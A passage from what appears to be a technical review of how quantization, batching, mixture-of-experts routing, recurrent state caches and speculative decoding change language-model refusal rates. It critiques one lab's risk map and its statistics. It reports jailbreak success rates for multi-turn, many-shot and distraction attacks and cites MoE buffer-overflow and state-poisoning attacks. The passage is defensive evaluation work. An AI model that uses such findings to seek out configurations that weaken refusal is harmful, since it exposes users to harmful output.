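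Results from dense models may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which developers often compress differently. The method in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compresses only the experts that the router selects and leaves the router and attention at their original precision. The router can still choose different experts, because its input comes from layers whose experts have changed. A useful test would record which experts the router chooses and which requests the model refuses, before and after compression.

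### When an expert is full

Some mixture-of-experts systems also limit how many tokens an expert can process in one batch. A common formula for this capacity is

capacity = *c* × (tokens in the batch × *k*) / (number of experts),

where *c* is a safety margin. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, *k* = 2 and *c* = 1.25, each expert accepts 20 tokens. If other users' tokens fill an expert first, the next token sent to it has to skip that expert or use another.

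The content of one request can then affect the answer to another, which the server's arithmetic prevents in an ordinary dense model. The effect can also be much larger than a rounding error, because the token loses an expert's whole contribution. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes such an attack. A server that lets every token use its chosen experts, however many tokens those experts receive, does not have this weakness.

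Newer time-saving methods can bring back the dependence on other requests in the batch. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe several that send tokens to experts the batch is already using, or limit how many different experts a batch may use. They tested refusal only for methods that choose experts separately for each token or layer. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether other users' requests weaken refusal under the batch-level methods, and the null result from three dense models does not cover them.

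### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models such as Mamba replace the growing KV cache with a state of fixed size, which the model updates at every token. In simplified form,

*h*ₜ = *a* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *x*ₜ,

where *h*ₜ is the state after token *t*, *x*ₜ is the new input, and *a* sets how much of the old state remains. Hybrid models combine such layers with attention.

A server rounds each entry in a KV cache once, but if it stores the state at low precision, it rounds the state again after every token, and a fraction *a* of the earlier error carries over. With *a* = 0.99, independent errors accumulate to about seven times the size of a single error, and errors in the same direction accumulate to 100 times. With *a* = 0.5, they accumulate to about 1.2 and 2 times. Long conversations could therefore be a particular risk for models that retain information for a long time, though it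 is unknown whether this affects refusal.

*Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026) tests this kind of rounding in small Mamba models and in the hybrids Granite 4.0-H and Falcon-H1. To isolate the effect, it rounds only the state and keeps the weights and activations at 32 bits. But it measures how far the models' predictions move on Wikipedia text, and the results on cache rounding showed that such measures can miss a drop in refusals. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) concerns a different threat, in which the attacker's text corrupts the state.

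No published study appears to have compared refusal in a state-space or hybrid model before and after quantization, or between prompts run alone and in a batch. Hybrids are the natural place to start, because a tester could quantize the weights, the KV cache and the recurrent state separately in one model and see which changes its refusals.

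## How one research programme turned its measurements into a risk map

In March 2026, Banterhearts Research Lab combined six of its studies, Technical Reports 138 to 143, into a single ranking of risks, with very low-bit weights first and the content of shared batches last. That order is probably right, but the numbers behind it are weaker than they look, and later work has changed some of the advice.

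| Tier | Condition | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 1: block | Q2_K weights | Never deploy |
| 1: block | Q3_K_S weights without a safety test | Test this model's refusals first |
| 2: validate | Multi-turn attacks below Q4_K_M | Run all eight attack methods before release |
| 2: validate | Long prompts to quantized models | Test with examples sent as separate turns |
| 3: monitor | Batches of more than one request | Add monitoring if batching changes the text of over 15% of replies |
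| 4: accept | Content of the other requests in a batch | None |

The lab estimates that a minimum check takes three to four hours of GPU time per model. It is less clear about how much to test. It calls for all eight multi-turn methods in its summary, at least four in its detailed protocol, and two in its minimum check.

The pass mark for chat services is also loose. A model passes if every method succeeds less than 20% of the time on 50 harmful requests. A method that succeeds on 9 of the 50 (18%) falls below that limit, although its true success rate could be as high as 31%.

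### What the 306,996 samples contain

The lab bases its ranking on 306,996 "evaluated samples". That total includes 52,825 judge labels for replies already counted and 23,632 records from earlier experiments that the quality study reanalysed. It also includes 152,022 records for the comparison of model families, but elsewhere the same report gives 127,224, the sum of that comparison's three runs. Subtracting the judge labels, the reanalysed records and the unexplained difference of 24,798 leaves 205,741 new replies and conversations, a third fewer than the lab's total.

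Most of the measurements concern the smallest risks, and the three batching studies account for 88% of the new data. The lab cites 78,425 samples as evidence that Q2_K is dangerous, but that figure counts all the data from the multi-turn and long-context studies, at every precision and including the judge labels. At Q2_K, those studies ran 4,400 conversations and prompts, using four models and the same 50 harmful requests. This is enough to detect a large effect on those requests, but it is much weaker evidence about other requests and models.

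### Worst cases against averages

Banterhearts Research Lab says quantization has 100 times the effect of batching, and advises engineers to divide their time accordingly. This compares the worst quantization results, such as a 35-point drop in refusals for Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, with an average for batching, the 0.16% of labels that changed across three models.

The gap is much smaller if we compare the worst cases on both sides. The 35-point loss is about 15 times the 2.39% of labels that batching changed in Phi-2. When a judge assigned the labels, the largest change in refusal in any Q2_K build in the later 51-build audit was 16.4 points, about seven times Phi-2's rate. But Phi-2's rate comes from an uncorrected keyword rule and counts changes in both directions, so a fairer figure for batching would be lower, which would widen the gap.

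Q2_K is clearly riskier than batching, but how many times riskier depends on which results we choose. That figure also matters little to an operator who would never use Q2_K. At Q4_K_M, refusal, as scored by the judge, changed by no more than 2.73 points.

Another headline claim is that safety degrades 13.9 times faster than quality in Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S. This matches a 13.64-point fall in refusal divided by a 0.98-point change in BERTScore. In the later audit, the BERTScore change was a gain, so quality had not degraded by this measure. The judge also measured a fall in refusal of only 3.64 points, which would reduce the ratio to 3.7. The ratio is a poor summary because its denominator is so small, but the advice to test refusal directly still makes sense.

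Some figures also changed between the original reports and the synthesis. An appendix lists SmolLM2-1.7B's flip rate under batching as 1.23%, compared with 0.38% in the original report. It lists SmolLM3-3B's as 0.76% instead of 1.54%. The lab also reports a 6.3-fold range between the most and least fragile models, which is impossible because the lowest rate is zero. Anyone using a number from the map should check it against the original study.

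### Is every model unsafe at Q2_K?

In the multi-turn study, attacks on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded in 15 of 400 conversations at Q2_K, fewer than the 23 at Q8_0. This is a counterexample to the claim behind the ban on Q2_K, which is that no tested model stays adequately safe at that precision under any type of attack.

The original results rule out the 30% to 40% success rate that an appendix to the synthesis gives for the best attacks on this build. Six of the 15 successes came from direct requests, so no other method can have succeeded more than 9 times in 50, or 18%.

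The published labels do support a weaker claim, that each of the four models failed at least one kind of attack at Q2_K. Llama-3.2-3B gave in to repeated pressure in 41 of 44 conversations and complied with 41% of requests that followed 128 examples of compliance. Avoiding Q2_K is a sensible precaution, especially since the Q4_K_M file of Llama-3.1-8B is only about 1.6 GiB larger than its Q2_K file.

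Banterhearts' *Phase 5 Decision Whitepaper* (2026), a shorter version for managers, extends the ban to "18+" models. The six studies tested only four models at Q2_K, and most of the others ran only in the batching experiments, with 16-bit weights. The 51-build audit later covered six models at Q2_K and rejected three of those builds.

### How independent are six studies from one lab?

The lab treats agreement between its studies as strong evidence because their designs and attacks differ. But Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B appear in all six studies, and Qwen2.5-1.5B appears in five. The multi-turn and long-context studies also use the same 50 harmful requests, and most of the labels come from one set of keyword rules. If those rules label broken Q2_K replies as compliance, several studies will agree because they share that error.

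A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors of *n* studies have an average correlation of ρ, and the studies are equally precise, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent studies. The lab counts four studies in support of the Q2_K ban. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 1.6 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, so this is only an illustration.

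Banterhearts Research Lab argues that scoring errors cancel out when the same rule labels both conditions. The multi-turn results cast doubt on this, because the rule seems to miss more refusals at Q2_K than at Q8_0. The ban would have better support if another lab got similar results using different requests and had people check the labels.

The lab lists 22 threats to the validity of its conclusions, including weak agreement between labellers and no correction for multiple tests across the six studies. It also states that nobody outside the programme has reviewed the work.

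### Turning a cell into a hypothesis

An extreme cell in the map is a good place to look for concentrated risk, but its value is a poor estimate of that risk because researchers picked the cell for being extreme. To turn it into a hypothesis, a researcher proposes a mechanism, predicts what else should happen if the mechanism is real, and preregisters the prediction. The researcher then tests the prediction on new prompts and, if the claim is general, on new models.

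The most extreme cell in the March map is the distraction attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K, which succeeded 50 times out of 50. When every attempt succeeds, the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

*n* / (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 50/53.84, or about 93%.

However, this bound does not account for the fact that this cell was chosen from the 192 in the multi-turn study. A cautious correction widens each cell's interval so that, with 95% confidence, all 192 intervals contain their true rates. That raises *z* to about 3.65 and lowers the bound to 79%. If the labels are right, the attack is therefore still very effective on these requests.

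The result still shows almost nothing about the effect of quantization, because the same attack succeeded 49 times out of 50 at Q8_0. A researcher studying the effect of rounding should choose a cell where the success rate changes a lot between precisions.

Llama-3.2-1B under repeated pressure is a good candidate for a check with human labels. After first refusing, it gave in 66 percentage points more often at Q4_K_M than at Q6_K. The extra rounding may make the model less likely to keep refusing, in which case a person reading new conversations should also find far more compliance at Q4_K_M. Or the Q4_K_M build may refuse in words the keyword rule misses, in which case the human labels should show little difference between the two builds.

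With 100 first refusals from each build, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about 14 points, which is small enough to tell the two explanations apart if the real gap is near the measured 66 points. If the human labels confirm the gap, the next step is to test other models, since a result from one small Llama model may not apply to them.

Rare effects need a different calculation. If each prompt has a probability *p* of changing its label, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change is

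*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

At the corrected batching rate of 0.16%, this is about 1,900 prompts. A test with 50 prompts would find no change 92% of the time, so a clean result is little evidence that batching is harmless.

A single changed label would also not show whether batching helps an attacker, because the change might be from compliance to refusal. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change from refusal to compliance. Reliably measuring which direction is more common would take dozens of changes, and observing 50 would take about 31,000 prompts.

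### Combinations without a measurement

The lab ran its multi-turn and long-context attacks in Ollama. Its main batching experiments used vLLM and unquantized weights. It also tested quantization with simultaneous requests, but only with single prompts, and Ollama may have processed those requests one after another. So no experiment shows whether batching affects a multi-turn or long-context attack on a quantized model.

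Banterhearts Research Lab acknowledges this gap but gives top priority to two different experiments. One section ranks the combination of quantization and batch content first, while another ranks the combination of quantization, multi-turn attacks and batching first.

An earlier projection from the lab added the separate effects together. The full calculation has another term:

success with both = baseline + effect of rounding + effect of batching + interaction.

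Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, rounding alone adds 10 percentage points and batching alone adds 0.2. If the effects were additive, the success rate with both would be 20.2%. If the measured rate is 23%, the interaction adds 2.8 points, which testing rounding and batching separately would not reveal.

Such an interaction could plausibly arise. Batching changed the text of 7% to 11% of replies in the lab's single-prompt tests. If it changed 10% of replies in a five-turn attack, about 34% of conversations would have at least one changed reply before the final request. The model reads those replies before it answers, and rounding might leave more of its decisions close to a tie. But a changed reply could make a later refusal either more or less likely, so the idea that these risks multiply is a conjecture.

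### Two ways to explore the gaps

A factorial design tests every combination of a few settings. The smallest useful one here has eight cells, which combine 16-bit or AWQ weights, one turn or five, and a request sent alone or in a batch of 32. All eight should run in vLLM so the software stays the same. Repeating the experiment with batch-invariant kernels would serve as a control, because the effect of batching should then disappear.

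Interactions are difficult to measure with small samples because each is a difference between two differences, so its estimate carries the noise of four cells. With success rates near 20% and a different set of 50 requests in each cell, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 6,100 requests per cell. Using the same requests in every cell would lower that number, but probably not to 50.

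An adaptive search tests each cell a few times, then concentrates on the cells where attacks succeed. On a 480-cell map like the one in the first section, testing every cell 50 times takes 24,000 attempts. An adaptive search could make 10 attempts in each cell, 20 more in the 120 cells with the highest success rates, and 100 with new prompts in the top 12, for a total of 8,400.

Adaptive search is closer to how an attacker works, and it finds very weak cells quickly. It can miss moderately weak ones, since a cell with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of producing no success in its first 10 attempts. The results also don't show how common weak cells are or which setting causes the weakness. A sensible approach is to search adaptively first, then run a small factorial experiment around what the search finds.

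Adaptive attacks could change the ranking too. The lab used fixed attack scripts and expects real attackers to raise success rates by the same proportion in every cell, which would preserve the order. But a cell already at 98% can't rise much further. Changing the attack can also reorder models, as happened with Nova 2 Lite in Cisco's tests.

### Q4_K_M loses its place as the general floor

In March, the lab recommended Q4_K_M as the lowest precision for safety-critical uses, although its own results already showed that many-shot attacks with separate turns usually succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B in that format. The lower precision had little to do with this weakness, since the attacks succeeded almost as often at Q8_0.

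In the June 2026 version of the 51-build audit, Kadadekar no longer treats Q4_K_M as safe by default. The table shows how many builds in each format failed the final safety check.

| Format | Builds | Rejected | Largest change in refusal, by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
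| Q2_K | 6 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 5 | 51.36 |

Kadadekar now calls Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor", so builds in this format still need a safety test. The evidence that it is safer than Q4_K_M is weak, because the two formats differ by only one rejected build and their largest changes in refusal are the same. None of the six Q5_K_M builds was rejected, but the true rejection rate could still be as high as 39%. The revision is a good reason to stop approving Q4_K_M builds automatically, but not to assume that one more bit solves the problem.

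The larger change to the map is that it now includes AWQ and GPTQ, which the March ranking did not cover. Nine of their 11 builds failed the check, although the switch from Ollama to Transformers may explain some of those failures.

### A stricter standard for judges

Kadadekar's *Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line* later set rules for when to trust a judge's labels. If two judges from different model families agree with a kappa of at least 0.70, one judge is enough. Between 0.40 and 0.70, at least three judges should vote, and below 0.40 the labels are not trustworthy.

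The main pair of judges in that work scored 0.69, just short of the first threshold. The March synthesis gives kappas of 0.10 for the multi-turn study and 0.23 for the many-shot study. The 0.23 measures agreement between a judge and a keyword rule. According to the original report, so does the 0.10, although the synthesis describes it as agreement between two judges. The new standard is meant for pairs of judges, so it may not strictly apply to either figure, but both are far below its lowest threshold. The second tier of the March ranking rests mainly on these two studies.

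Kadadekar also found that classifiers built to detect harm agreed with general-purpose judges less often than chance would predict, with kappas from −0.13 to −0.26. The general-purpose judges labelled whether a reply was a refusal, while the classifiers rated the harmfulness of the request and reply together. A general-purpose judge can therefore label a firm refusal of a terrible request safe while a classifier labels the same exchange harmful. A vote that includes both kinds of judge would mix two different measurements.

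### Speculative decoding

The same work adds speculative decoding, a serving method that the March map did not include. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The process then repeats. This saves time because checking several tokens together is faster than producing them one by one.

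With greedy decoding and the strict form of the check, the large model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself. The text should therefore match what the large model would produce alone, apart from tiny numerical differences like those caused by batching. In practice, 90.66% of replies were identical.

Kadadekar found no measurable effect on safety in 18 comparisons on plainly harmful requests. The tests included a 70-billion-weight model, a quantized draft model and one chosen to be adversarial. The study measured each difference with Cohen's *h*:

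*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The largest value was 0.024. That corresponds to about 1.2 percentage points if the refusal rate is near 50%, and about 0.5 points if it is near 95%.

The result applies only to greedy decoding, but most public services use random sampling. Some servers use a looser check, which accepts any drafted token that the large model gives a high enough probability. The looser check changed none of the safety rates under greedy decoding, but with sampling it could let the small model influence the reply somewhat. As with the FP8 cache, a test of the looser check with sampling should include jailbreaks that the large model refuses only about half the time.
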